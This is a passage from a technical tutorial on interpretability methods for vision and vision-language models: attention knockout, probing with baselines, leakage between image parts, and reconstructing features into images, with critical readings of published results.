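In attention knockout, a researcher uses a hard mask to block chosen connections and checks whether the model's answer changes. Geva and colleagues introduced the technique in 2023 to trace how language models recall facts, and others have since applied it to models that answer questions about pictures.

Such a model usually has a vision encoder, often a vision transformer, and an adapter that converts the encoder's patch tokens into inputs for a language model. The experiments below block attention in the language model, so, as with AtMan, the image tokens may already contain each other's content before the intervention begins.

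The language model receives the image tokens, then the user's prompt, then its own answer as it generates it. Each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so content moves forward from the image to the prompt and the answer. A knockout stops a target set of tokens from attending to a source set. Later tokens outside the target set can still attend to the source set and pass on its content.

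Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, first tested how far information about an object had spread to other tokens before reaching the language model. They used LLaVA 1.5 and 100 photographs with questions such as "What is on the bed?" When they replaced the tokens of the object's own patches with an average token, 33% of the correct answers became wrong. Also replacing one ring of neighbouring tokens raised this to 87%, and a second ring raised it to 92%. Replacing 40 random tokens had no effect. Much of the information about the object therefore seems to be in tokens just outside its outline, although replacing the rings also removes surroundings that help to identify it. Replacing the high-norm tokens instead made only 3% of the answers wrong, so LLaVA's answers hardly depended on them in this task.

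They then left the tokens intact and applied attention knockout to the last token before the answer, from which the model predicts the next word. The table shows the fraction of the original performance that remained.

| Tokens blocked from the last token | Layers 1–10 | 5–14 | 11–20 | 15–24 | 21–31 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Object and one ring | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
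| All other image tokens | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

Blocking the last token's attention to the object hurt performance most in the middle to late layers, which suggests that the last token gets information from the object there. But even blocking its attention to the object and the surrounding ring in every layer left 67% of the performance, whereas replacing the same tokens had left only 13%. This is probably because other tokens, such as those of the question, could still attend to the object and pass its content to the last token. Neo and colleagues ruled out the bottom row of image tokens as a relay, since blocking it from all the other image tokens changed nothing.

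*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) blocked every token after the image from attending to the object's tokens, four layers at a time. In LLaVA models, this did the most harm in the early to middle layers and almost no harm in later ones. The tasks differ, but the two results are consistent if the question's tokens take in information about the object early and the last token collects that information later.

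Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, tested the route through the prompt directly. They asked InternVL2, a model with 76 billion parameters, to "describe the image" and blocked the generated tokens from attending to any image token in any layer. Another language model then compared the objects in the new description with those in the original one. The measure was the F1 score:

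$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

where $TP$ counts the objects in both descriptions, $FP$ those only in the new one and $FN$ those only in the original. Because matching objects is ambiguous, even descriptions from a nearly unaltered model scored only about 0.8.

With the image blocked, the average over 80 photographs was still 0.4. The words "describe the image" are the same for every picture, so the model must have relied on image content already copied to the prompt's tokens, which Kaduri and colleagues call query tokens. These tokens held a coarse version of the picture. The model still described a black cat in a white sink, but it left out the tap and the toothpaste, and it described an officer's white cap as black.

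Kaduri and colleagues also measured how useful this stored content was for later yes-or-no questions about an image. The model answered 61.0% correctly when it had only the tokens of the original prompt, and 84.8% when it had the whole image. Guessing would give about 50%. Adding the 5% of image tokens that had received the most attention to the prompt tokens raised accuracy to about 81%.

When the prompt's tokens were blocked from attending to the image instead, the F1 score fell to 0. In the published examples, the model replied that it couldn't describe images, although the generated tokens could still attend to every image token. A failed answer after a knockout therefore doesn't prove that the content was inaccessible, because the model may have lost only the step that normally makes it use the content.

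Image information also reaches the last token mainly by indirect routes in a newer model. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-VL-4B, stopping the last token from attending to the image in all layers had a negligible effect, while stopping the text tokens from attending to the image did the most damage. Stopping the last token from attending to the text tokens did much less damage. Special tokens in the prompt, which the experiment did not block, may have carried the content instead.

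### Blocking one class of image token from the others

In all these knockouts, at least some image tokens could still attend to the blocked ones. *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) points out that this preserves the blocked tokens' content, whereas deleting the tokens would discard it.

Wu, Kim and Akata (2026), in *From Drop-off to Recovery*, blocked the exchange between image tokens. They trained a probe at each layer of the language model to label every patch, for example as "ceiling" or "sky". In some indoor photographs, the probes labelled parts of the ceiling as sky in early layers and corrected some of these errors in later ones. To find out whether attention between image tokens caused the correction, Wu and colleagues collected the set $B_c$ of image tokens with a predicted label $c$. They then set

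$$s_{ij}=-\infty\qquad\text{for all } i\in I,\; j\in B_c$$

in every layer of the language model, where $I$ contains all the image tokens. Even the tokens in $B_c$ could no longer attend to themselves or each other, but they kept their content in the residual stream.

Blocking the tokens labelled "sky" made the errors disappear sooner. Blocking the correctly labelled ceiling tokens made the errors last longer, and in the middle to late layers more patches had the wrong label than in the unaltered model. Image tokens had evidently been receiving both helpful and misleading content from each other. The evidence is a set of label maps for images that Wu and colleagues selected because they contained such confusions, so it doesn't show the average size of the effect.

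With this knockout, information from the blocked tokens can't reach the other image tokens indirectly inside the language model. Image tokens can't attend to the prompt, which comes later, and nothing before the image contains picture content. By the induction proof for hard masks, the other image tokens therefore can't depend on the blocked tokens' initial states in the language model, as long as the choice of blocked tokens stays fixed. They can still depend on the pixels of the blocked patches, because the vision encoder mixed information between patches earlier.

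### One layer, several layers or all of them

The conclusions a knockout supports depend on which layers it covers. Suppose the fur token receives 0.2 units of information about the collar's colour in each of three layers, and the model names the colour correctly if the total is above 0.3. Blocking any one layer leaves 0.4 units, so the answer stays correct. Blocking two leaves 0.2, and the model fails. Testing the layers one at a time would therefore show no effect, even though the model answers correctly only when at least two of them are unblocked.

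| Layers blocked | If the answer changes | If the answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| One | The model relied on this layer's connection, and other layers did not make up for it | The content may have arrived earlier, later or through other tokens |
| A window | The model relied on these layers together | Layers outside the window, or other tokens, were enough |
| From one layer onward | The model still needed the connection after that point | The model already had what it needed from this connection, or could get it elsewhere |
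| All | The model relied on this connection somewhere | The connection was unnecessary, but other routes may carry the same content |

A changed answer can also mean that the mask disrupted the model in some other way, as when InternVL2 replied that it couldn't describe images.

*VLA-Trace* (2026), which studies models that control robots, describes an all-layer knockout as a measure of whether a pathway is necessary overall. This knockout can't show which layer matters, a limit that Wu and colleagues acknowledge for their own experiment. A null result across all layers also doesn't show that the content is absent. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the last token didn't need to attend to the image because it could get the content from the text.

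Blocking attention from a chosen layer onward is the most direct way to find when copying is complete. Kaduri and colleagues stopped both the prompt tokens and the generated tokens from attending to the image, starting at different layers. Starting at layer 40 hardly changed the descriptions. When they instead allowed this attention only in layers 20 to 40, about a quarter of the total, the F1 score stayed between 0.75 and 0.81, so those layers were enough to transfer almost everything the descriptions needed. A knockout in a single layer after layer 40 would therefore have almost no effect, even though the later tokens already contained a detailed account of the image.

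## Testing with probes whether the region is still encoded

If blocking a connection leaves a model's answer unchanged, the region's content may still be in the tokens. A small classifier, called a probe, tests this more directly. If the probe can predict the collar's colour from the tokens that remain after suppression, and nothing else in the picture indicates the colour, then some of the collar's content has survived.

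### Setting up the test

For the collar, the procedure is:

1. Choose an attribute that is visible only in the region. The collar's colour qualifies, but "contains a dog" doesn't, because the fur shows it too.
2. Run labelled photographs through the network with the suppression switched on and save the tokens. The network's own parameters stay frozen.
3. Set aside the region's own tokens, which still hold its content, and train a probe to predict the attribute from the rest.
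4. Measure the probe's accuracy on photographs that it didn't train on.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with a baseline whose features cannot contain the region's pixels, and compare the two accuracies.

The usual probe is linear. It computes a score $w_c\cdot x+b_c$ for each colour $c$, where $x$ is the token and $w_c$ and $b_c$ are learned, and predicts the colour with the highest score.

The choice of tokens in step 3 can determine the result. If a single background token holds the colour, averaging 195 patch tokens shrinks that content to 1/195 of its size, and a probe on the average may miss it. It is safer to probe the class token, each register, the average and some individual patch tokens separately. With that many probes, one may score well by chance, so the best one needs a test on new photographs.

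A hard mask on the region in every layer provides such a baseline. The masked network should otherwise match the network under test, with the same types of readout and probe and the same number of training images. An exact match is hard to achieve. A network that never trained on incomplete images may handle them badly, which lowers the baseline and makes leakage look larger than it is. Fine-tuning on incomplete images, as Covert and colleagues did, helps but makes the baseline a slightly different network.

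### Guessing from context

The baseline accounts for what a probe can predict from correlated regions, such as the colour of a bird's head from the colour of its wing.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) reports such guessing in models that first predict readable attributes, such as the colour of a bird's tail, and then use them to name the species. The researchers blacked out parts of each bird and measured how much the predicted attributes, which range from 0 to 1, changed. Covering the part that an attribute describes changed the prediction by 0.113 on average, while covering an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. In one example, the model's prediction of the tail's colour stayed the same with the tail covered, so the model must have inferred the colour from the rest of the bird.

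They also derive a limit on how wrong such guesses need to be. Suppose $s$ clues elsewhere in the image each point to a value of the attribute. Each clue is right with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$ and occurs in at least a fraction $\beta$ of the images. Then some predictor that uses only the clues has an error of at most

$$\epsilon\le\alpha+(1-\beta)^s$$

The first term covers misleading clues and the second covers images with no clue. With five clues, each 95% reliable and each present in half of the images, the limit is 0.05 + 0.03, or about 8%. The second term is calculated as if the clues occurred independently, so the limit is too low if they tend to occur together, as the colours of a bird's back and wings do.

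An experimenter can avoid the problem by randomising the attribute, for example by giving every collar a random colour without changing any pixel outside the region. The surroundings then contain no clue to the colour, so the baseline falls to chance and any probe accuracy reliably above chance is leakage.

Randomising the attribute doesn't stop a network from mixing regions. Raman and colleagues made simple pictures in which each position held a triangle or a square, chosen independently of the others. Their networks learned to name every shape perfectly, but the most damaging distortions of the image outside a shape still shifted the prediction for that shape by at least 0.4 on average.

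### Placing a score between a floor and a ceiling

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe's score means little by itself and proposes two reference points. The floor is the score that a probe can reach from restricted information, here the image without the region. The ceiling is the score that the full information allows. Garg calls the gap between them the headroom, and reports the share of it that the probe recovers:

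$$U=\frac{P_{\text{probe}}-P_{\text{floor}}}{P_{\text{ceiling}}-P_{\text{floor}}}$$

Suppose the baseline (the floor) predicts 70% of collar colours correctly, a probe on the kept tokens 80%, and a probe on the collar's own token (the ceiling) 95%. Then the kept tokens recover 10 of the 25 points between floor and ceiling, so $U$ is 40%. If the ceiling were 72%, the test could show very little, whatever the kept tokens contained. Underestimating the floor or the ceiling makes $U$ too high.

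Garg used this to re-examine published results on language models. One concerned a network trained on the moves of the board game Othello, in which discs change colour when the opponent surrounds them. A linear probe predicted whether each square was black, white or empty with an accuracy of 0.74, well above the chance level of 0.46. But a predictor that used only who had placed each disc, ignoring later colour changes, reached 0.80. The probe's score was therefore no evidence that the network encoded those changes. When the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty" instead, a linear probe reached 0.99 against a floor of 0.81, which showed that the network did hold the information, in a form that the first set of labels had missed.

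The ceiling matters when an engineer compares different sets of images. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated scientific studies, then tested them on noisier ones. The share of variation that a probe could explain fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe recovered 82% of the headroom, compared with 78% before, so its lower score is not evidence that the network lost information. Similarly, a collar probe may do worse on blurry photographs because the colours are harder to make out, even if the same share of the visible colour information leaks.

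Subtracting the baseline's score can also hide leakage. Suppose the collar is one of two colours, and the surroundings indicate the right one in 80 of 100 photographs and the wrong one in the other 20. Suppose also that the kept tokens reveal the colour only in those 20. A probe on the kept tokens gets those 20 right and guesses half of the other 80 correctly, so it scores 60, which is 20 below the baseline. Yet the surroundings and the kept tokens together identify the colour in all 100 photographs.

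Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the baseline's features to both probes:

$$\text{gain}=P([B;\,x])-P([B;\,0])$$

Here $B$ stands for the baseline's features and $x$ for the tokens under test. The first probe receives both, and the second receives $B$ with zeros in place of $x$. In the example, the gain is 100 − 80 = 20 photographs. Hewitt and colleagues applied the method to language models, where each word's own vector already carries much information about whether the word is a noun or a verb. Simple subtraction suggested that such information fades in the later layers of the model RoBERTa. With conditional probing, they found that only the part already available from the word itself fades.

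### Leakage between parts of birds and faces

In *Metonymy in vision models*, Aniraj and colleagues apply a baseline of this kind to vision transformers. Metonymy means using one thing to stand for a related one, such as "the crown" for a monarch. The researchers use the word for features of one body part that also describe the rest of the body.

They used CUB, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and CelebA, which has 202,599 photographs of celebrity faces. In CUB, 248 yes-or-no attributes each describe one of seven body regions, for example whether the bill is hooked or the wings are blue. In CelebA, 32 attributes each belong to one of eight parts, such as the hair or the mouth. An existing method, PDiscoFormer, divided each bird or face into parts without using part labels. The researchers matched the resulting parts to the named ones by position.

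They then trained a separate linear probe on the features of each discovered part $k$ to predict the attributes of *all* the parts. Their measure, part specificity, shows how much better an attribute's own part predicts it than the other parts do:

$$\mathrm{PS}_g=\frac{1}{|K_g^+|}\sum_{k\in K_g^+}\mathrm{mAP}_g^k-\frac{1}{|K_g^-|}\sum_{k\in K_g^-}\mathrm{mAP}_g^k$$

Here $g$ is a named part such as the head, $K_g^+$ contains the discovered parts that match it, and $K_g^-$ contains the others. The mean average precision, $\mathrm{mAP}_g^k$, measures how well the probe on part $k$ ranks images with an attribute of $g$ above images without it. A perfect ranking scores 1. The final score is the average of $\mathrm{PS}_g$ over the named parts. If head features scored 0.40 on head attributes and features from the other parts averaged 0.38 on the same attributes, the head's specificity would be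 0.02.

Real correlations between body parts also lower specificity, so Aniraj and colleagues measured it with both late masking and early masking, which served as the baseline without leakage.

| Model | Birds, late | Birds, early | Faces, late | Faces, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| DINO | 0.036 | 0.056 | 0.021 | 0.260 |
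| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |
| CLIPpy | 0.027 | 0.057 | 0.037 | 0.261 |
| DenseSSL | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.036 | 0.257 |
| SelfPatch | 0.047 | – | 0.056 | – |
| SAM | 0.017 | – | 0.094 | – |

With late masking, the wrong part of a face predicted an attribute almost as well as the right one. Early masking raised specificity in every model that had both scores. Aniraj and colleagues report about a threefold increase for birds and a tenfold increase for faces, but the averages of the seven models give about twofold and sevenfold. The researchers included the last four models in the table because their training or design favours local features, but even these had low specificity with late masking.

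Birds scored much lower than faces with early masking, probably because the birds' attributes correlate more. A bird's head and wings often share a colour, while wearing a hat has little to do with whether someone is smiling. If only late masking had been tested, the two sets of images would have scored about equally badly.

The comparison is flawed because the two conditions also differ in their readout. For late masking, the researchers averaged the patch tokens of each part. For early masking, they probed a separate copy of the class token for each part. Even if a class token and a patch average receive the same information, they can differ in which attributes are easy to read from them. Averaging patch tokens in both conditions would have isolated the effect of the mask. It would also have provided early-masking scores for SelfPatch and SAM, which the researchers left out of that condition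 because those models have no class token.

The change of readout is unlikely to explain the whole result. Under early masking, the wrong parts became much worse at predicting an attribute, while the right parts stayed well ahead. A readout that was better for all parts would have raised the scores of the wrong parts too, and one that was worse for all parts would have tended to shrink the gap between right and wrong parts. The large effect on faces is therefore good evidence of leakage, but its exact size is uncertain. The evidence from birds is weaker. In MAE, a model trained to fill in missing patches, specificity rose only from 0.033 to 0.040, which a change of readout could easily produce.

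Specificity also measures leakage only indirectly, because it rises both when the right part predicts better and when the wrong parts predict worse. A more direct measure would be the wrong parts' late-masking score minus their early-masking score, using the same readout for both.

### Chest X-rays

Aniraj and colleagues used another measure for medical images, because a finding such as fluid or a collapsed lung can appear in different places. They used CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, and a companion set called CheXlocalize, in which radiologists had outlined the findings on some of these X-rays. For each finding in an image, they took the part whose features predicted it most strongly and checked whether this part overlapped the radiologists' outline. The score is the share of images in which it did, averaged over ten findings.

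With early rather than late masking, the score rose from 0.53 to 0.62 for RAD-DINO (trained on chest X-rays), from 0.49 to 0.57 for DINOv3, and from 0.52 to 0.56 for DINOv2. Aniraj and colleagues conclude that features in the unmasked model mix information from different places, so a prediction often comes from outside the diseased area.

More than half of RAD-DINO's gain comes from one finding, pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), where the score rose from 0.40 to 0.90. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025), which tests how well language models locate findings in the same X-rays, lists only 10 test images with a pneumothorax. Both scores are possible with 10 images, so the increase probably reflects five of them. Over the other nine findings, RAD-DINO's average rose from 0.54 to 0.59. For lung lesions, with 14 test images, the score fell from 0.43 to 0.36, a difference of one image.

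Even one pixel of overlap counts, so a part that covered the whole chest would always score 1. This doesn't affect the comparison between late and early masking, because both used the same kind of parts, but it matters a great deal when comparing conditions whose parts differ.

### Does isolation explain the trained variants?

Aniraj and colleagues next trained models to find the parts and predict the attributes together. The single-stage version finds parts in the features of a frozen network and predicts from those features, which is late masking. The two-stage versions pass the parts to a second network, which processes each part separately. The researchers tried three ways of connecting the stages:

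- Hard masks assign each patch to one part and block all attention between parts. Because this assignment is all-or-nothing, the training signal from the second network can't easily adjust the parts.
- Soft masks use the first network's graded probabilities to adjust the attention scores. The training signal gets through, but so does some content from other parts.
- Straight-through masks compute the output with hard masks but calculate the training signal as if the masks were soft.

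In a formula, the straight-through output is

$$H=\mathrm{SG}(H_{\text{hard}})+H_{\text{soft}}-\mathrm{SG}(H_{\text{soft}})$$

where $\mathrm{SG}$ leaves a value unchanged but blocks the training signal through it. The two soft terms cancel in the output, so its value is exactly $H_{\text{hard}}$, while the training signal flows only through $H_{\text{soft}}$.

| Version | Specificity, birds | Specificity, faces | Overlap, X-rays |
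|---|---|---|---|
| Single stage | 0.035 | 0.017 | 0.58 |
| Two stages, hard masks | 0.052 | 0.163 | 0.56 |
| Two stages, straight-through masks | 0.056 | 0.167 | 0.76 |
| Two stages, soft masks | 0.046 | 0.167 | 0.28 |

Aniraj and colleagues attribute the X-ray score of 0.76 to strict isolation, which they say forces the model to use the correct region. They take the score of 0.28 for soft masks as proof that even a little flow across the boundaries makes the model exploit leakage again.

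The table doesn't support this reading. Hard and straight-through masks isolate the parts equally well, but only the straight-through version beat the single-stage model on X-rays. The hard-mask version scored about the same as the single-stage model, 0.56 against 0.58. If leakage caused low scores, the single-stage model should have had the lowest, since its parts can mix freely in every layer. Instead it scored twice as high as the soft-mask version. On faces, soft masks matched straight-through masks in specificity.

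A simpler explanation is the size of the parts. In the appendix, Aniraj and colleagues report that the parts found by the single-stage, hard-mask and soft-mask versions often covered only the left lung, while those found by the straight-through version covered both lungs. Larger parts are more likely to touch a radiologist's outline, and a single pixel of overlap is enough to count. The researchers link the larger parts to isolation, arguing that a model that can't borrow content from elsewhere has to include more of the image. Isolation may have this effect when the training signal can also enlarge the parts, but it isn't sufficient alone, since the hard-mask version is isolated too and its parts were often smaller. Testing whether the straight-through model also predicts from better locations would require giving all versions the same parts or comparing each score with the overlap of a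 randomly chosen part.

The specificity scores have similar problems. The single-stage model's backbone stayed frozen, while the second network in the other versions kept training, so isolation was not the only difference between them. Specificity also depends on more than leakage. Frozen DINOv3 with early masking scored 0.266 on faces and the hard-mask version scored 0.163, although neither lets content pass between parts.

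Isolation lowered accuracy. With only the isolated second stage, mean average precision fell from 72.0 to 63.5 on faces and from 34.7 to 34.2 on birds. On X-rays, the area under the ROC curve, explained below, fell from 87.6 to 81.0 out of 100. Adding the predictions of both stages gave 73.9, 36.3 and 88.4, slightly better than the single-stage model. Aniraj and colleagues present this as evidence that accuracy and local reasoning are compatible, but the combined prediction lacks the guarantee that isolation provides, because the first stage still uses features that mix information from the whole image.

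### When the probe fails

If a probe does no better than the baseline, this type of probe, with this amount of training data, found nothing in these tokens. The content may still be there in a form the probe can't use. Hewitt and colleagues compare an encrypted document with the original. Both contain the same information about the document's topic, but a simple classifier can find the topic only in the original.

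Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, produced such a case on purpose, without using vision models or attention masks. Their main experiments use tiny autoencoders, networks that compress 16 numbers into 4 and then try to reconstruct the 16. Each number represents a feature that is present in a tenth of the inputs, and is zero when the feature is absent. They first trained each network to reconstruct everything, then trained it to keep its output for one feature, B, close to zero.

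They measured detection by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a classifier scores a random input with B higher than a random input without it. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They applied a linear probe and a more flexible one, boosted trees, to the four compressed numbers. Boosted trees add up many small decision trees that each split the data at a series of thresholds.

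| State of the network | Linear probe | Boosted trees | Boosted trees, noise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before suppression | 0.867 | 0.931 | 0.915 |
| After suppression, whole network trained | 0.511 | 0.722 | 0.502 |

B was still encoded after suppression. The boosted trees detected it, although the linear probe did not. Training had shrunk B's contribution to the four numbers to about a ninetieth of its original size.

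The trees probably succeeded partly because the inputs were simple. In about 21% of them, none of the other 15 features is present. The compressed numbers are then exactly zero without B and slightly off zero with it. Decision trees can pick out a narrow band of values around zero, which a linear probe cannot. A detector that recognised only these cases and guessed the rest would score about 0.68, not far below 0.72. Photographs don't have exactly empty surroundings, so a flexible probe may gain less from a faint trace of a collar.

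Adding noise a tenth of the typical size of the original compressed numbers was enough to hide what remained of B. This shows that the trace was present but fragile.

In another version, Samanta and colleagues froze the encoder and trained only the decoder. The output for B fell to chance (0.504), although the compressed representation hadn't changed and the linear probe still scored 0.867. Restoring a single parameter, the bias of B's output, raised the output's score to 0.820. An output that no longer responds to a feature is therefore even weaker evidence that the feature was removed than a failed probe is.

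They also tried to recover B by taking absolute values just before the output. The output became larger, but it was larger for inputs *without* B than for inputs with it, and the detection score fell to 0.159. A test of recovery therefore has to include inputs without the feature. A probe that outputs "red" more often has recovered the collar's color only if it does so mainly for red collars.

To interpret a failed probe, an engineer can check what it would have detected. If the same probe also fails on the unsuppressed network, its failure after suppression is not evidence that the suppression removed anything. For a finer check, the engineer can add a small, known fraction of the collar's value vector to the kept tokens and increase it until the probe succeeds, which gives the smallest trace of that kind the probe can detect. More training images and a nonlinear probe can lower this limit,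 but the comparison is fair only if the baseline gets the same improvements.

### Present, readable and used

"The representation still encodes the collar" can mean three different things, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The content is present | Some change to the region's pixels changes the kept tokens | Change only the region and compare the tokens |
| The content is linearly readable | A linear probe gains something from the kept tokens that the surroundings don't provide | Compare the probe with a matched baseline |
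| The content is used | Changing this content inside the network changes the output | Intervene on the tokens and observe the output |

Content that is linearly readable must be present, but content can also be present without being linearly readable, as the autoencoders showed. Even a difference in the last decimal place counts as presence. With a correct early mask, even that difference is missing, so no probe, however powerful, can get any information from the collar itself.

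A probe can find information that the network doesn't use. The probe has its own parameters, trained to find the collar's colour, and the rest of the network may ignore the direction that encodes it. Garg therefore uses the floor and ceiling only to judge what a probe's score can show, and leaves the question of use to interventions. The network can also use content that isn't linearly readable, because its later layers are nonlinear. Tomczyk and colleagues found that the accuracy of some image classifiers collapsed when each part had to be encoded alone, so those classifiers evidently do rely on leaked content.

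## Testing with reconstruction whether the region can be recovered

A probe tests for one attribute at a time, so one trained to predict the collar's colour won't reveal whether information about a name tag on the collar also survived. Feature inversion, which turns a model's internal features back into an image, could show both without a list of attributes to test. But a reconstructed collar doesn't prove that information from the region survived, because a good decoder can draw a plausible collar on a dog's neck without it.

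### Two ways to turn features into an image

One way is to search for an image that produces the same features. Let $z^*$ be the features of the original image and $z(x)$ the features of a candidate image $x$. The search starts from noise and adjusts the candidate step by step to reduce the mismatch:

$$\hat x=\arg\min_x\;\lVert z(x)-z^*\rVert^2$$

Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) use a general form of this loss in *Readout Representation*. Searching over raw pixels tends to produce fine, unnatural patterns, so they often add a Deep Image Prior. An untrained convolutional network then generates the candidate image, and the search adjusts the network's parameters instead of the pixels. This network produces smooth textures more easily than noise, but it has never been trained on pictures of dogs or collars.

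If suppression has removed the region exactly, changing the region's pixels $r$ doesn't change $z(x)$, so the loss is flat in those directions:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial r}\lVert z(x)-z^*\rVert^2=0$$

A search over raw pixels would therefore leave the region as the noise it started from. A Deep Image Prior would still fill the region with some smooth texture, because its untrained network produces the whole image at once.

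The other way is to train a decoder $D$ on many images and their features:

$$\min_D\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert D(z(x))-x\rVert^2$$

The best possible decoder under this loss outputs the average of all the images that fit the features:

$$D^*(z)=\mathbb{E}\left[x\mid z(x)=z\right]$$

If the features don't determine the collar's colour, this decoder draws a blend of the usual colours. A decoder trained with a loss that rewards realism tends instead to pick one likely collar and draw it sharply, so a sharp reconstruction is not evidence that the features kept the detail.

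Training a separate decoder for every layer is expensive. Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, divide the network into stages and train a small decoder $D_j$ to undo each one:

$$L_j=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x_{j-1}-D_j(x_j)\rVert^2$$

Here $x_0$ is the image and $x_j$ is the output of stage $j$. To reconstruct an image from stage 2, they run $D_2$ and then $D_1$. For DETR, an object detector that puts a convolutional network in front of a transformer, this reduced the number of parameters to train from 358 million to 96 million. It barely reduced the number for an ordinary vision transformer, which they divided into only two stages.

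### What researchers have recovered

The result depends heavily on which tokens researchers invert. In *Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion*, Calvo-González and Fleuret (2026) inverted the class token and the register tokens of a DINOv2 model, using a Deep Image Prior and 20,000 search steps. From the class token of a photograph of a dog, they recovered texture and general meaning, but not the dog's pose or position. They expected this because DINOv2's training makes the class token insensitive to cropping, flipping and changes of colour. Reconstructions from the registers had slightly more structure, but objects were still in the wrong places.

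This result comes from one photograph, and a search can also fail because it gets stuck before it matches the token. The result still matters when inverting a class token to look for a collar, because any trace of red leather left in the token might appear anywhere in the reconstruction, and comparing only the dog's neck could miss it.

Patch tokens preserve much more detail. When Rathjens and colleagues reconstructed photographs from the last layer of a Base-size vision transformer, a classifier identified 60% of the reconstructions correctly, compared with 84% for those made from the tokens before the first layer. They also recoloured objects in six ways before reconstructing the images. The vision transformer's reconstructions kept the new colours at every stage, while DETR's shifted towards typical colours, turning a green stop sign red, for example.

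Disturbing the features doesn't easily destroy an image either. Onoo and colleagues added noise to the features of 64 photographs and measured the change by correlation distance, which is 0 for identical patterns and 1 for unrelated ones. In the lower and middle layers of VGG19, an older convolutional network, the reconstructions stayed within 0.1 of the original images even after the noise moved the features by 0.7. The lower and middle layers of DINOv2 and the lower layers of CLIP behaved similarly. A method can therefore change the tokens a great deal without removing anything. However, these experiments reconstructed images from whole layers, in which many features overlap in content. The traces of a single collar in other tokens are less redundant, so they are easier to destroy.

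### Decoders that fill the hole

An older example shows how a decoder can mislead. In *Image Compression using only Attention based Neural Networks*, Luka, Negrel and Picard (2023) built a network that compresses an image into 64 vectors, called queries. In one photograph, query 11 attended mainly to part of a roof. When they left it out and decoded the other 63, the decoder still filled the area with roof texture.

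Luka and colleagues conclude that the area could be inferred from information in other patches. The other queries may have held content from the missing part of the roof, or the decoder may have continued the roof around it. A single reconstruction can't distinguish between these explanations. The training loss also favoured a convincing fill, because it compared images by perceptual similarity instead of pixel by pixel.

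In the other example, guessing is the only explanation. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Demystify Self-Attention in Vision Transformers from a Semantic Perspective*, used a vision transformer trained to restore hidden parts of photographs. When they hid a fox's face, the model restored it from what was left, including the ears. When they hid the whole head, it failed. The model received none of the hidden pixels in either case, so the results differed only because the surroundings gave it less to work from the second time.

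*VisRes Bench* (2025) adds a score to this kind of test. A model of the same type, a masked autoencoder, fills in a hidden square. The test then checks which of four pieces of the same image, one of them the hidden original, is most similar to the fill. The fill matched the original less often as the square grew. Any success in such a test comes from the surroundings, so the similarity between a reconstructed region and the original mostly measures how predictable the region is. A small, ordinary collar on a dog would score well even after exact removal.

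Whether a reconstruction shows damaged tokens can depend on the decoder. Rathjens and colleagues replaced a random 20% of the tokens with identical noise. In DETR, their standard decoder filled the gaps so plausibly that the reconstructions didn't show which tokens had been replaced. They then trained a decoder that reconstructed each part of the image only from the token at that location. This decoder made the damage visible in the same features. The damage was fainter after DETR's transformer encoder than before it, which suggests that the encoder had carried some content from neighbouring tokens into the damaged ones.

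In the vision transformer, the damaged patches stayed visible as noise and the other patches looked normal, even when the noise entered before the first layer. Rathjens and colleagues take this as evidence that each token mainly describes its own patch. They also turned off all attention between patch tokens, so only the class token could attend to them. After fine-tuning, this network still classified about 69% of ImageNet photographs correctly.

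Neither result rules out leakage. A decoder can reconstruct an undamaged patch from that patch's own token and gains little from faint traces of other patches, so those traces may be present without affecting the reconstruction. The earlier finding that one patch token was enough to classify the whole image about 76% of the time also suggests that tokens carry information about other patches. A network that can learn to work without exchanging information between patches may still do so when the exchange is available.

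Decoders can also lose content that the features hold. Calvo-González and Fleuret used a decoder trained on ordinary photographs to reconstruct frames from a simulated robot task. The reconstructions had the right layout but the wrong colours, which they attribute to the difference between simulated images and photographs. So if a collar is reconstructed in the wrong colour, the cause may be a poorly matched decoder.

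One way to deal with guessing is to choose content that a decoder would guess wrongly. In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave pictures of animals with an unusual number of legs to three frozen language models that accept images. They then reconstructed each picture from the image tokens in the language model's last layer. They trained the reconstruction system only on real photographs.

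Two people then counted the legs in the reconstructions. The unusual number had survived in 93.4% of the pictures for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and in 97.8% for each of the other two models, a small Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5-4B. A decoder that relied on its prior would have drawn the normal number of legs, so the reconstructions are strong evidence that the information was in the tokens. Yet all three models scored close to zero on questions about these animals, which makes a wrong answer poor evidence that information has been removed. The decoder had access to all the image tokens, including those that covered the legs, so the experiment doesn't show whether information from a suppressed region leaks into other regions' tokens.

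### Two objects in the same place

A more general test can be run without knowing what the decoder expects. It uses two versions of one photograph of a dog, identical except that the collar is red in one and blue in the other. Both versions use the same mask. The network processes each version with suppression switched on, and the same decoder then receives every token except the region's own.

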